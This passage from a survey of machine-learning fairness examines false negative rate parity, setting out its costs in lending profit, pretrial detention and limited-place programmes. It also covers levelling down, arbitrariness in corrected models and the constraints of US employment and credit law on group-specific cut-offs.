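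This justifies some separate cut-offs, but not the ones FNR parity requires. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical argument against equalising false positive rates, accepts that groups with different interests may need different cut-offs. It objects that equalising error rates requires different cut-offs regardless of those interests. The same objection applies to FNR parity, which sets cut-offs by how the scores are distributed rather than by what treatment achieves.

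A second reply is stronger where the score is not calibrated within each group. If a score of 0.3 corresponds to a true risk of 30 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in another, a shared cut-off already treats people with equal risks differently. Separate cut-offs can correct this and may also reduce overall error. The racial gaps in the radiograph models could come from miscalibration or from real differences in how common the findings are. Lotfinia and colleagues compared ranking and error rates, which cannot distinguish between these causes. A hospital can find out by checking calibration within each group, provided that the recorded diagnoses are equally reliable across groups. If the score is miscalibrated, recalibrating it is a more direct remedy than separate cut-offs, although some of the FNR gap may remain.

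*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) raises a practical problem with any parity condition tied to a cut-off. Doctors often see the score itself and weigh it with everything else they know, and a hospital that uses a fixed cut-off may change it later. In the invented example, lowering both cut-offs by 0.2 to find more cases would reduce the FNR from 36 per cent in both groups to about 16 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B. The change would not affect calibration within groups, which does not depend on the cut-off.

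## Costs counted in profit, crime and limited places

The overall error rate counts every mistake equally, but most organisations consider some mistakes worse than others. One bad loan can wipe out the income from several good ones, and some programmes have only a fixed number of places. Several researchers have measured how parity affects profit, crime or the number of people a programme fails to reach. Most of them corrected the model with group cut-offs and none reported a result for EG, so their findings are mainly about threshold optimisers.

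### A lender's profit

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. People counted as defaulters if they went at least 90 days without paying a debt on at least one account over the next 18 to 24 months. The positive label is repayment, so a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid, and a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

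The imagined lender breaks even on applicants with an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. That was the rate at a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans. Breaking even there means that the income from 82 good loans pays for 18 defaults, so a false positive costs about 4.6 times as much as a false negative. In convenient units,

profit = 18 × good loans − 82 × defaults

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit | Loss |
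|---|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each race | 100% | none |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| FNR parity | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 30.2% |

The most profitable rule uses race, because it sets each racial group's cut-off at the score where 82 per cent of that group repay. A lender that started with one cut-off for everyone would lose 6.5 per cent of its profit by switching to cut-offs that equalise false negative rates across groups.

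Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as FNR parity because it also constrains lending to people who would default. The scores predicted repayment best for White people, the largest group. FNR parity equalizes only the share of reliable borrowers who get loans across groups, so the lender can still use those better predictions to turn down White applicants who would default. Equalized odds prevents this by holding every group to the lowest ROC curve.

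In an invented group of 1,000 applicants, 800 would repay a loan and 200 would default. The lender earns 18 units on each repaid loan and loses 82 on each default. If it approves 70 per cent of the reliable applicants and 10 per cent of the defaulters, its profit is 18 × 560 − 82 × 20 = 8,440 units. If it has to approve 20 per cent of the defaulters instead, profit falls to 6,800. The group's error rate rises by only two percentage points, but profit falls by 19 per cent, because profit is what remains after losses on defaults are subtracted from earnings on repaid loans.

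The percentages are not a forecast for a real bank. At the 82 per cent cut-off, the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2 per cent. Hardt and colleagues instead used default on any account, because a higher default rate makes the difference between equalized odds and FNR parity easier to see. They also gave every loan the same gain and the same loss, and required exact parity, although allowing a small gap between groups would probably have recovered much of the lost profit.

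The calculation also leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. Wu and colleagues argue that denying a credit card to someone who deserves one does more social harm than granting one to someone who doesn't. A regulator who agreed would want a lower cut-off than the lender's for everyone, and would measure the cost of parity relative to that lower cut-off.

### Violent crime in Broward County

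Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much violent crime would increase if courts enforced parity when deciding whom to detain before trial. They had records of 3,377 Black and White defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS dispute. They trained a logistic regression, without race as an input, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Every rule they compared detained 30 per cent of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. They chose the cut-offs on 70 per cent of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits.

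| Parity condition | What has to be equal for Black and White defendants | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share detained | 17% | 9% |
| FPR parity | share detained among those with no later violent arrest | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional demographic parity | share detained among those with a similar number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

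None of these is FNR parity when violent arrest is the positive label. The second row becomes FNR parity if the labels are swapped, so that staying free of violent arrest is the positive outcome and release is the positive decision. A false negative is then a person detained needlessly. As in the lending case, the constraint then protects people who would have done well if given the chance, so the 7 per cent figure is the one to compare with the lender's 7.2 per cent.

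Both figures would look smaller as error rates. Under the safest rule, roughly 63 of every 1,000 defendants would be released and then arrested for a violent crime. This estimate combines the detention rates that Corbett-Davies and colleagues published with the county's rates of violent rearrest (21 per cent for Black and 12 per cent for White defendants). A 7 per cent rise adds four or five people. The share of detainees who would have been arrested for violence falls by about 1.5 points, from 35 per cent, and the overall error rate rises by a little under one point, about the same as in many of the benchmark experiments.

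The estimate assumes that detention would have prevented two years of violence, although most people spend much less time in jail awaiting trial. The published table also gives no margins of error.

### One risk cut-off, and the replies to it

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use these results to argue for a single cut-off. They define the benefit of a detention rule as

benefit = violent crimes prevented − c × people detained

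where c is the cost of detaining one person, counted in crimes. Detaining someone is worthwhile when that person's risk is above c. Race doesn't enter into it, so the rule that prevents the most crime for a given number of detainees has one cut-off. They object, as many clinicians would, that separate cut-offs treat people with equal risks differently. They also expect that American courts would be hostile to such a rule.

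The single cut-off detained 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of White defendants. Among those with no later violent arrest, it detained 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of White defendants.

A single cut-off does not guarantee equal treatment either, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves point out with an invented case. In it, 20 per cent of defendants of each race would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30 per cent. An official who wants to release every White defendant uses criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 per cent, but ignores the records of White defendants and gives them all 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. The defence of a single cut-off therefore depends on the score using the available information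 equally well for each group.

Another weakness is the assumption that every violent crime does the same harm and every detention has the same cost. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention that detaining a defendant who is the only carer for her children costs more than most detentions. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) reworks the Broward data with costs that vary between people, depending on factors such as the alleged crime and the length of detention. The best cut-off for each person is then the cost of detaining them divided by the harm of the crime they might commit. Like treatments that help some groups more than others, varying costs weaken the case for one cut-off but do not support parity.

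Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime than for minor offences, because the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crime is consistent with victims' reports.

In the broadest reply, Aziz Huq (2019), a law professor and one of the study's co-authors, argues that a criminal justice algorithm should be judged by its long-term effect on racial stratification rather than by any abstract definition of fairness. The Broward calculation counts only immediate costs and benefits, so it leaves out what heavier detention does to a neighbourhood over the years. Applying Huq's test would require evidence that neither a parity condition nor a single cut-off provides.

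Some of the conflict also comes from the choice between jail and release. If a court supervised risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them, each false positive would do less harm, whichever cut-offs the court used.

### A fixed number of places

The Broward rules all detained the same number of people, and many other decisions work this way because places, beds or inspectors are limited. If N people compete for k places, P of them are truly positive, and the rule fills every place, then

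overall error rate = (P + k − 2 × true positives found) / N

When the number of places, k, is fixed, only the number of true positives can change. Enforcing parity moves places from some people to others, and each true positive lost adds two errors, one for the person left out and one for the person wrongly chosen. Fixing k also removes a confound that inflated several of the losses on benchmark data, where the corrected classifier flagged far more people than the original.

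Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, measured how much FNR parity reduced precision, the share of chosen people who are truly positive. They used six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and two image collections, and tested every number of places from 1 to 100 per cent of the population. The average loss ranged from 0 to 1.4 percentage points and was smaller than under demographic parity on every dataset. These averages somewhat understate the loss parity can cause, because they include cases in which nearly everyone gets a place and there is little to lose. On four of the datasets, the loss was largest when places were scarce.

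Goethals and colleagues also proved that, with a fixed number of places, minimising the highest group FNR to help the worst-served group leads to equal FNRs. As long as one group is worst off, moving a place to it from a better-off group lowers the highest FNR.

The loss can be far larger when the model predicts much worse for one group than for the other. Goethals and colleagues found that the loss grew when they added noise to that group's features alone, and Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, proved that it has no upper limit. Suppose there are 100 places and two groups of 1,000, each with 100 people who would benefit. In group A, the model can identify 100 people who each have an 80 per cent chance of benefiting. In group B, it cannot distinguish between people and gives everyone a 10 per cent chance.

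| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Found in A | Found in B | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find as many as possible | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| FNR parity | 11 | 89 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 50 | 50 | 40 | 5 | 45 |

Equalising false negative rates gives nearly all the places to the group the model has the least information about, and most of those places go to people who will not benefit. The loss would be greater if the condition were rarer but the model still identified 100 people in group A as likely cases.

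The last row shows Bachmat and Livni Navon's proposed alternative. It compares the number of people found in each group with the number the model would find if that group had every place, here 80 and 10. With two groups, it always finds at least half as many people as the unconstrained rule, but it leaves the FNRs far apart, at 60 per cent in group A and 95 per cent in group B.

In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) use one cut-off for everybody, arguing that American law often forbids separate ones. Their method picks the cut-off that minimises a weighted sum of the FNR, the FPR and the gap in true-positive rates (TPRs). If that cut-off would select more people than there are places, the method raises it until the number fits. They tried 9,000 combinations of weights, data and models, and the limit on places alone determined the cut-off in 80.8 per cent of them.

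In those cases the weight on fairness has no effect. With places for a quarter of the people, the gap in TPRs was 25 points between the sexes on census income data and 32 points between Black defendants and others on COMPAS. When the limit on places does not bind, a heavier weight on fairness can move the cut-off up or down. On COMPAS, a sixfold increase in that weight narrowed the average gap from 19.5 to 16.4 points, but the overall TPR fell from 32.5 to 26.2 per cent, so the cut-off must usually have risen and left places empty. Adding places helped much more, as tripling them from 10 to 30 per cent of the population raised the average TPR from 25.5 to 52.5 per cent.

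Singh and colleagues also report that equalized odds produced no more true positives than a lottery. They do not explain how they built that comparison, and separate cut-offs on an informative score should normally beat a lottery, so the result is weak evidence against threshold optimisers.

### Four programmes where parity cost little

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss of accuracy from equalising false negative rates in four real problems with limited places. Johnson County in Kansas could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San José in California had too few inspectors to visit its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties each year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support the 10,000 students in one region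 most likely to drop out. The fourth problem, based on public data, was to help 1,000 school fundraising projects that might miss their targets.

The correction is a threshold optimiser for a list of fixed length:

1. Rank the people in each group by score, using a past cohort whose outcomes are known.
2. For each person, work out what share of the group's true positives rank at least as high.
3. Merge the groups into one list in order of that share and take the first k people. Each group then has about the same TPR.
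4. Count how many of the k came from each group, and take the same number of top scorers from each group in the next cohort.

Before correction, the better-served group's true positive rate was 50 per cent higher than the other group's in the jail data, and the disparity reached 250 per cent in the student data. The correction greatly reduced these disparities on later cohorts. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In the jail data, the result held for lists of many lengths.

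The contrast with Broward County is partly due to the units used. There, a 7 per cent rise in violent crime corresponds to a loss of about 1.5 points of precision, close to Rodolfa and colleagues' limit of one point. Even a one-point loss on a list of 10,000 students would mean that 100 students who needed help did not get it.

The loss also depends on how many people are swapped and how much their risks differ. In Broward County, equalising false positive rates replaced about 42 detainees per 1,000 defendants, and the people released were on average about ten percentage points more likely to be arrested for violence than the people detained in their place. Replacing 50 people on a list of 500 with others whose risk was only four percentage points lower would lose two true positives, or 0.4 percentage points of precision.

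Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why their exchanges reduced accuracy so little. A short list puts the cut-off high in the ranking, where there are many true positives just above and just below it. The models may also have predicted about equally well for each group, unlike in Bachmat and Livni Navon's extreme cases. They did not test either explanation. Goethals and colleagues agree only in part, because they found negligible losses on very short lists only when the model was good and the base rate was much higher than the share of people selected.

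It also matters whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. When a programme can reach only a few of the people who need it, every group's FNR is close to 100 per cent. A TPR of 6 per cent in one group and 3 per cent in another is a ratio of two to one but a difference of only three percentage points, and closing that gap changes the outcome for few people.

### Evidence from systems in use

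All these costs come from calculations on past records. Some of the underlying models have had field trials, but those trials did not measure these costs. A four-month trial in San José in 2017 confirmed that the model predicted housing violations accurately. An evaluation in Johnson County was still under way when Rodolfa and colleagues wrote.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two randomised trials of risk assessment in criminal justice. In Philadelphia, a risk tool reduced the burden of supervision without a significant rise in reoffending. In Virginia, agencies that had adopted supervision guidelines built on a risk tool were nearly twice as likely to release defendants. Neither trial compared a model before and after a parity correction, and none of the four field studies tested a threshold optimiser or EG.

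The closest thing to a field test is an earlier project by Rodolfa and colleagues in Los Angeles, which used group-specific cut-offs to choose people for social services intended to keep them out of jail. They report fairer predictions with a very modest loss of accuracy. That result concerns who would be selected, and whether those people were better off also depends on how caseworkers used the predictions and whether the services worked.

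## Who bears the cost

Totals such as the overall error rate, a lender's profit or the number of violent crimes leave out how the losses divide between groups. A gap in FNRs can close because the classifier misses fewer people in the worse-served group, because it misses more in the better-served group, or through some of each:

fall in the gap = fall in the worse-served group's FNR + rise in the better-served group's FNR

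The last term divided by the reduction in the gap is the share of that reduction that comes from making the better-served group worse off. In the invented example used to introduce the threshold optimiser, separate cut-offs can close the gap in several ways.

| Correction | Cut-offs, A and B | FNR, A | FNR, B | Overall error rate | Positives missed among 1,000 members of each group | Share of narrowing from A |
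|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 25% | 50% | 25.0% | 292 | – |
| Lower B's cut-off | 0.50, 0.33 | 25% | 25% | 26.9% | 208 | 0% |
| Move both | 0.60, 0.40 | 36% | 36% | 26.0% | 297 | 42% |
| Raise A's cut-off | 0.71, 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 27.1% | 417 | 100% |

Lowering only group B's cut-off gives almost the same overall error rate as raising only group A's, but raising A's misses twice as many positives. The correction with the lowest error finds 48 more positives in B but 53 fewer in A, so it misses five more people than no correction.

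The share can exceed 100 per cent if the FNR rises in both groups, and it is negative if the FNR falls in both. It can also differ between methods applied to the same model. In the opioid-treatment study's random forest, the increase in Black patients' FNR accounts for roughly an eighth of the narrowing of the gap under EG and two thirds under separate cut-offs.

### Reweighting and small groups

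Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, applied this decomposition to an older correction that gives each training example a fixed weight:

weight = (share of people in the example's group × share with its label) / share with both

Reweighting gives more weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be if group and label were unrelated. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each set of conditions. In group B, 10 per cent of people were truly positive. In group A, which made up a fifth or a half of the population, the figure was 7, 10 or 13.5 per cent. Whenever the base rates differed, the group with the higher base rate started with the lower false negative rate, and reweighting raised that group's false negative rate.

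| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Rise in its FNR, points | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of narrowing from this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | 6.1 | 82 | 74% |
| Half | 3.6 to 5.3 | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| Majority (80%) | 2.0 | 20 | 15% |

In the first row, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, and the gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. In a population of 10,000, that means about 16 more missed cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so anyone who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement with no apparent downside.

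Small groups lose more because reweighting pulls each group's predictions towards the base rate of the whole population, which the majority mostly determines. For a logistic regression that includes group membership and fits the data well, reweighting has the same effect as moving the cut-offs, here from a shared 0.50 to about 0.57 for the minority and 0.48 for the majority. The minority's false negative rate also rose with five other kinds of model, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. One of these, a decision tree, had almost no gap between the groups before reweighting, but afterwards had a gap of 4.3 points in the other direction.

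EG and reweighting both work by changing weights. EG keeps adjusting them until the error rates meet the constraint, whereas reweighting sets them once and in effect aims at equal selection rates. Ionescu and colleagues did not test EG or separate cut-offs, but they suggest that cut-offs chosen to equalise FNRs might avoid some of the harm.

Cut-offs that minimise the overall error have a similar problem, however, because they move further for the group with fewer true positives. In the invented example, the rise in group A's FNR accounts for 75 per cent of the narrowing if A is a fifth of the population, 42 per cent if it is half, and 15 per cent if it is four fifths. These figures match the simulation closely by coincidence, but the direction of the effect is not coincidental. Most of the narrowing comes from the change in a small group's FNR, which rises if it started as the lower of the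 two and falls if it started as the higher.

The simulated labels were also correct. If doctors screen a minority less often for postpartum depression, the group's recorded base rate may be too low. Reweighting would then raise the group's predicted risks, which might correct an error instead of causing one.

### An audit of race-by-sex groups

A correction can also equalise error rates between races and between sexes while harming a smaller group, such as women of one race. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Yash Vardhan Tomar looked for this harm in four census tasks: predicting income, employment, public health insurance and whether a person had moved. Tomar compared ordinary logistic regressions with several corrections, including a threshold optimiser constrained to equalized odds, using 28 train-test splits of each task and five random seeds.

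The threshold optimiser narrowed the gap between race-by-sex groups by 8.7 percentage points, but performance fell.

| | Loss of accuracy, points | Loss of balanced accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Worst-off race-by-sex group | 13.3 | 3.2 |

Much of the difference between the columns arises because the optimiser maximised balanced accuracy. On either measure, the worst-off group lost no more than the population as a whole. But which group was worst off often changed, so the before and after figures in the second row often describe different groups.

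Tomar measured how much further accuracy fell for the hardest-hit group than for the population. After correction, the median excess was 5.6 points of balanced accuracy. Pairs of uncorrected models that differed only in their random seed had an excess of 6.2 points, so the correction's figure is no larger than noise. In plain accuracy, the excess was 7.6 points after correction and 5.6 for the uncorrected pairs.

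The same comparison changes how the audit's figure for hidden regressions should be interpreted. Tomar took every case in which a correction narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, and counted it as a hidden regression if the gap between race-by-sex groups widened by at least one point or the lowest accuracy among those groups fell by at least half a point. By this test, 94.2 per cent of the threshold optimiser's improvements came with a hidden regression.

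To find out how often hidden regressions appear by chance, Tomar applied the test to pairs of uncorrected models, treating one as if it were a correction of the other. The models differed only in the random seed, which also changed the records that the audit sampled. Of these pairs, 55.0 per cent counted as hidden regressions. The race-by-sex groups typically had about 160 test records each. At 75 per cent accuracy, a group of that size has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a drop of half a point could easily be due to chance.

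Most of the optimiser's improvements also lost too much accuracy for the audit to recommend them. The audit's main selection rule allows a loss of at most one point, and only 1.7 per cent of the improvements met that limit. Among those 256 cases, the regression rate was 61.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 53.5 to 70.1). The interval includes the rerun rate of 55.0 per cent, so the regression rate for the acceptable models is not distinguishable from noise.

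That result does not show that the optimiser is harmless, because discarding every case with a large loss of accuracy also discards most of the harm. The cutoff also uses plain accuracy, so some of the measured loss reflects the optimiser's change of goal. When Tomar kept all the cases and judged the worst-off group by balanced accuracy instead, the rate was 74.6 per cent, compared with 50.2 per cent for reruns. The optimiser did make predictions worse, but mostly across all groups.

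When the optimiser lowered the worst-off group's accuracy, a different group became the worst-off in 73.4 per cent of cases, compared with 58.4 per cent in reruns. A correction can therefore change which group gets the least accurate predictions, even when the lowest accuracy barely changes.

Tomar calls the general loss "levelling down" and attributes it to equalized odds, which limits every group to the lowest ROC curve. FNR parity doesn't impose that limit, so it should cause less levelling down.

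### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to closing a gap between groups by making one worse off when this does nothing for the other. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in White ones. Its designers could flag more borderline Black patients, which would mean extra scans but fewer missed cancers. They would stop when there were too many false alarms, with part of the gap still open. They could then close the rest only by flagging fewer White patients, which would leave some cancers untreated and help no Black patient.

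Standard methods routinely equalise error rates partly by making predictions less accurate for the group that had the lower error rate. Parity requires the groups to have the same rate but doesn't specify what that rate should be, and the software preserves the most accuracy by changing predicted labels near the cut-off in both groups. When Mittelstadt and colleagues used Fairlearn's exponentiated-gradient method to equalise false negative rates on the Adult data, the true positive rate rose for women and fell for men. A fairness report that gives only the size of the gap would not show the fall for men.

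Philosophers have long used the same objection against strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself even if nobody benefits. In one example, a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard, and the only equal outcome is for all three to drown. A real case arose in Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court let the closure stand in 1971. Everyone lost the pools equally, but the closure still expressed contempt for the Black residents who had asked to use them.

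Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some circumstances. A college that spends lavishly on men's sport may be unable to afford the same for women, so it can only reach equality by spending less on men. Levelling down can also be a temporary tactic. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. They argue that cancer detection is different because detecting one patient's tumour does not reduce the ability to detect another's.

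That is true of predictions but not always of the decisions based on them. If a hospital can scan only 500 people, scanning one patient means not scanning another, so extra misses in the better-served group free up scans for the other group. The objection is therefore strongest where the number of positive decisions is unlimited.

Its force also depends on how bad a false positive is. In the invented example, raising group A's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.60 produces 53 more false negatives and 44 fewer false positives per 1,000 members. Patients at risk of cancer would probably reject that exchange, but people for whom a false positive means an unnecessary operation might accept it.

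### Minimum rates, better data and incentives

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with a minimum rate for every group, such as a TPR of at least 65 per cent. A group already above the minimum can keep its most accurate cut-off, because lowering its rate does not help to meet the minimum.

In the invented example, setting a minimum TPR of 64.4 per cent moves only group B's cut-off, to 0.40. Group B then has the same FNR as it would under parity, while group A's stays at 25 per cent. The overall error rate is 25.6 per cent, compared with 26.0 per cent under parity, but a gap of about 11 points remains between the groups' FNRs. Raising the minimum to 75 per cent closes that gap and increases the overall error rate to 26.9 per cent.

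Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern for selection rates on the Adult training set. Raising women's rate to match men's lost more accuracy than ordinary parity did, but raising it only to the rate women reach under ordinary parity lost less.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows mathematically that giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, whereas giving more weight to equality can lower the advantaged group's. This result applies when each group's loss depends only on its own cut-off, so it does not cover groups competing for a fixed number of places. Goethals and colleagues proved that, in that case, helping the worst-served group leads to equal FNRs.

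Someone also has to choose the minimum, and a group just above it has no claim to further improvement, however far it lags behind the others. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard having to choose as an advantage because it forces people to discuss how much harm is acceptable.

Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers some ads to reduce differences in who sees them. The settlement's targets did not include a minimum for the total number of times ads were shown. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the measured differences shrank, but that the changes raised advertisers' costs and reduced the number of people who saw ads for opportunities. This case concerns exposure to ads, not error rates, but it is rare evidence of levelling down outside a simulation or benchmark.

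Better data can also narrow the gap in error rates by improving predictions for one group without worsening them for the other, although part of the gap may remain if the groups' underlying risks differ.

Hardt and colleagues defend parity itself by pointing to the incentive it creates. Under equalized odds, a lender loses money until it improves its predictions for the group it predicts worst. On this view, the loss of accuracy in the better-served group is useful because it puts pressure on the lender to make that improvement.

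Mittelstadt and colleagues allow a version of this argument. They suggest that a developer could deliberately lower a model's performance for the advantaged group, often the largest set of customers, to make the product hard to sell until it works for everyone.

The argument that equalising error rates gives decision-makers an incentive to collect better data is more convincing for lenders than for hospitals. A bank that has to approve more defaulters loses its own money, but when a hospital misses more cancers, most of the harm falls on patients, who cannot improve the model. The argument also depends on decision-makers acting on the incentive. Hardt and colleagues derive the incentive from the geometry of ROC curves and do not test whether any organisation collected better data because of it.

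### Chance and arbitrary decisions

Individuals can also be treated unequally even when error rates are equal across groups. When a correction uses a random mix of cut-offs, two people in the same group with the same score can get different answers, and the same person can get different answers on two runs. Narla noticed this when results from Fairlearn's threshold optimiser changed between runs that should have been identical. Setting the optimiser's random seed made the results repeatable, but a random draw still decided some people's labels. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* objects that the added errors fall on people by chance rather than on those whose cases are most uncertain.

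Parity can sometimes be achieved without randomising decisions. *Fairness vs Performance* shows that, under its assumptions, the best compromises between a decision-maker's benefit and group fairness use fixed cut-offs for each group. For some fairness measures, though, the best rule accepts people below a cut-off and rejects those above it, so applicants with a better chance of success are rejected in favour of weaker ones from their own group.

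Chance can also enter during training. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained ten models on the same data with different random seeds, then applied EG and other corrections to each. On data about American high-school students, the uncorrected random forests mostly agreed about each student. After EG, the models still agreed about roughly half of the students, but they split almost evenly on 20 per cent.

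On Brazilian college entrance exam data, the corrected models reduced the average gap in error rates from 28 to 4 points, while accuracy fell only from 67 to 66 per cent. Neither measure reflected a change in how much scores varied between seeds. Compared with the uncorrected models, EG's scores varied less for half of the people and much more for the other half.

A fairness constraint can replace one best classifier with several. In an example from Long and colleagues, a single cut-off minimises the error but leaves a gap of 15 points between groups. If the gap may be at most 10 points, two cut-offs tie for the lowest error, one on each side of the original. People who score between them are accepted under one and rejected under the other, and there is no basis in the data for choosing either cut-off.

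The comparison probably overstates EG's effect on decisions. EG averages yes-or-no labels to get its scores, so they are often near 0 or 1, and when a decision changes between seeds, the score often changes a lot. An ordinary model also reverses its decision when its score moves only from 0.49 to 0.51. Counting changed decisions would be a fairer test than measuring the spread of scores.

Averaging many corrected models reduces the variation in people's scores. For the people whose scores varied most, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data brought the variation down to the level of the uncorrected models. The gaps between groups stayed small, although Long and colleagues could not prove that they always would. Averaging also multiplies the training time, a serious drawback for a method that already refits its model many times.

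Uncorrected models can be arbitrary as well. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) refitted models on different subsamples of the same training data, including 100 logistic regressions on COMPAS, and found that predictions varied far more for some people than for others. Once the researchers took this into account, most of the benchmark datasets were close to fair before any correction. Some of the gaps that researchers have tried to close may therefore reflect unstable predictions, and averaging predictions across models could help without a parity constraint.

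Corrections also differ in how many people they affect. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) compared methods with similar accuracy and fairness by the share of people whose label differed from the original model's. On COMPAS, this share varied by up to 15 percentage points among methods constrained to equal selection rates. Threshold optimisers and other post-processing methods changed the fewest labels, as expected, since they start from the existing model.

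Besides moving decisions between groups, many corrections change who is selected within each group, and often the total number selected, according to *Reranking individuals* (2024). A fixed cut-off for each group keeps its members in the same order, so nobody loses a place to a lower-scoring member of the same group. EG retrains the model and can reorder everyone, so a person may lose a place to someone in the same group whom the original model ranked lower.

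## When group membership is barred, missing or wrong

A threshold optimiser needs to know a person's group at the moment of decision, while EG needs this information only in training. The difference hardly matters in experiments, because benchmark datasets record everyone's group, but it can determine which method an employer or a lender is able to use.

### Employment law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 comes close to explicitly banning threshold optimisers in hiring and promotion. An employer choosing whom to hire or promote may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores for" them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (GovInfo, *§ 2000e–2*). Congress added this ban in 1991, with no exception for adjustments meant to help a disadvantaged group.

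EG's legal position is less clear. Title VII separates disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race or sex, from disparate impact. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice hits one group harder and the employer cannot show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. An EG model that does not take the group as an input applies the same formula to everyone, which looks neutral. But the employer chose that formula with race or sex in mind, and Title VII makes an employment practice unlawful if either was "a motivating factor", even if the employer also had other reasons.

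In the employer's favour, *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) notes that using group membership only in training fits fairly well with *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In that 2009 case the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern, but said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. No court appears to have decided whether a machine-learning score is an employment-related test, or whether using race only in training is disparate treatment.

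FNR parity is also an uncertain defence against a disparate-impact claim, because such claims usually compare selection rates, and two groups with the same FNR can have different selection rates if their base rates differ. A rejected applicant can also win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative practice with less disparate impact, which might be a retrained model that predicts nearly as well.

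In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The order could not repeal Title VII's disparate-impact provision, which is still in the statute.

### Credit law in the United States

Lenders face a broader ban. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids creditors to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another rule permits it (US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*). The race-specific cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues calculated for an imagined lender would almost certainly be illegal for a real one. Lenders also may not consider that an applicant declined to state their race or sex, so they cannot set a separate cut-off for "not stated".

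Age is different because a statistically sound scoring system may use it, as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. Any system may favour those applicants. A lender could therefore probably lower the cut-off for older applicants, but not raise it. If older applicants started with the lower FNR, the lender could close the gap only by changing the cut-offs for younger applicants, which the rules restrict more tightly.

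Lenders may also lack the group labels that EG needs. According to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a manual from the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, creditors can collect data on race and sex for purposes such as monitoring, but otherwise face limits on asking. Regulation B lets them gather some otherwise barred information to test their own compliance, but not to evaluate creditworthiness. The text doesn't specify whether training a scoring model counts as evaluation.

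Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", until a CFPB rule issued on 22 April 2026 removed it with effect from 21 July. The regulation now requires intent, but its commentary still forbids neutral criteria that work as proxies for a protected characteristic if the lender designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender that uses EG to retrain its model so that more Black borrowers who would repay get loans may be choosing the weights on neutral features to advantage people by race. The rule has therefore removed one legal reason to correct a credit model, but the correction is still open to legal challenge.

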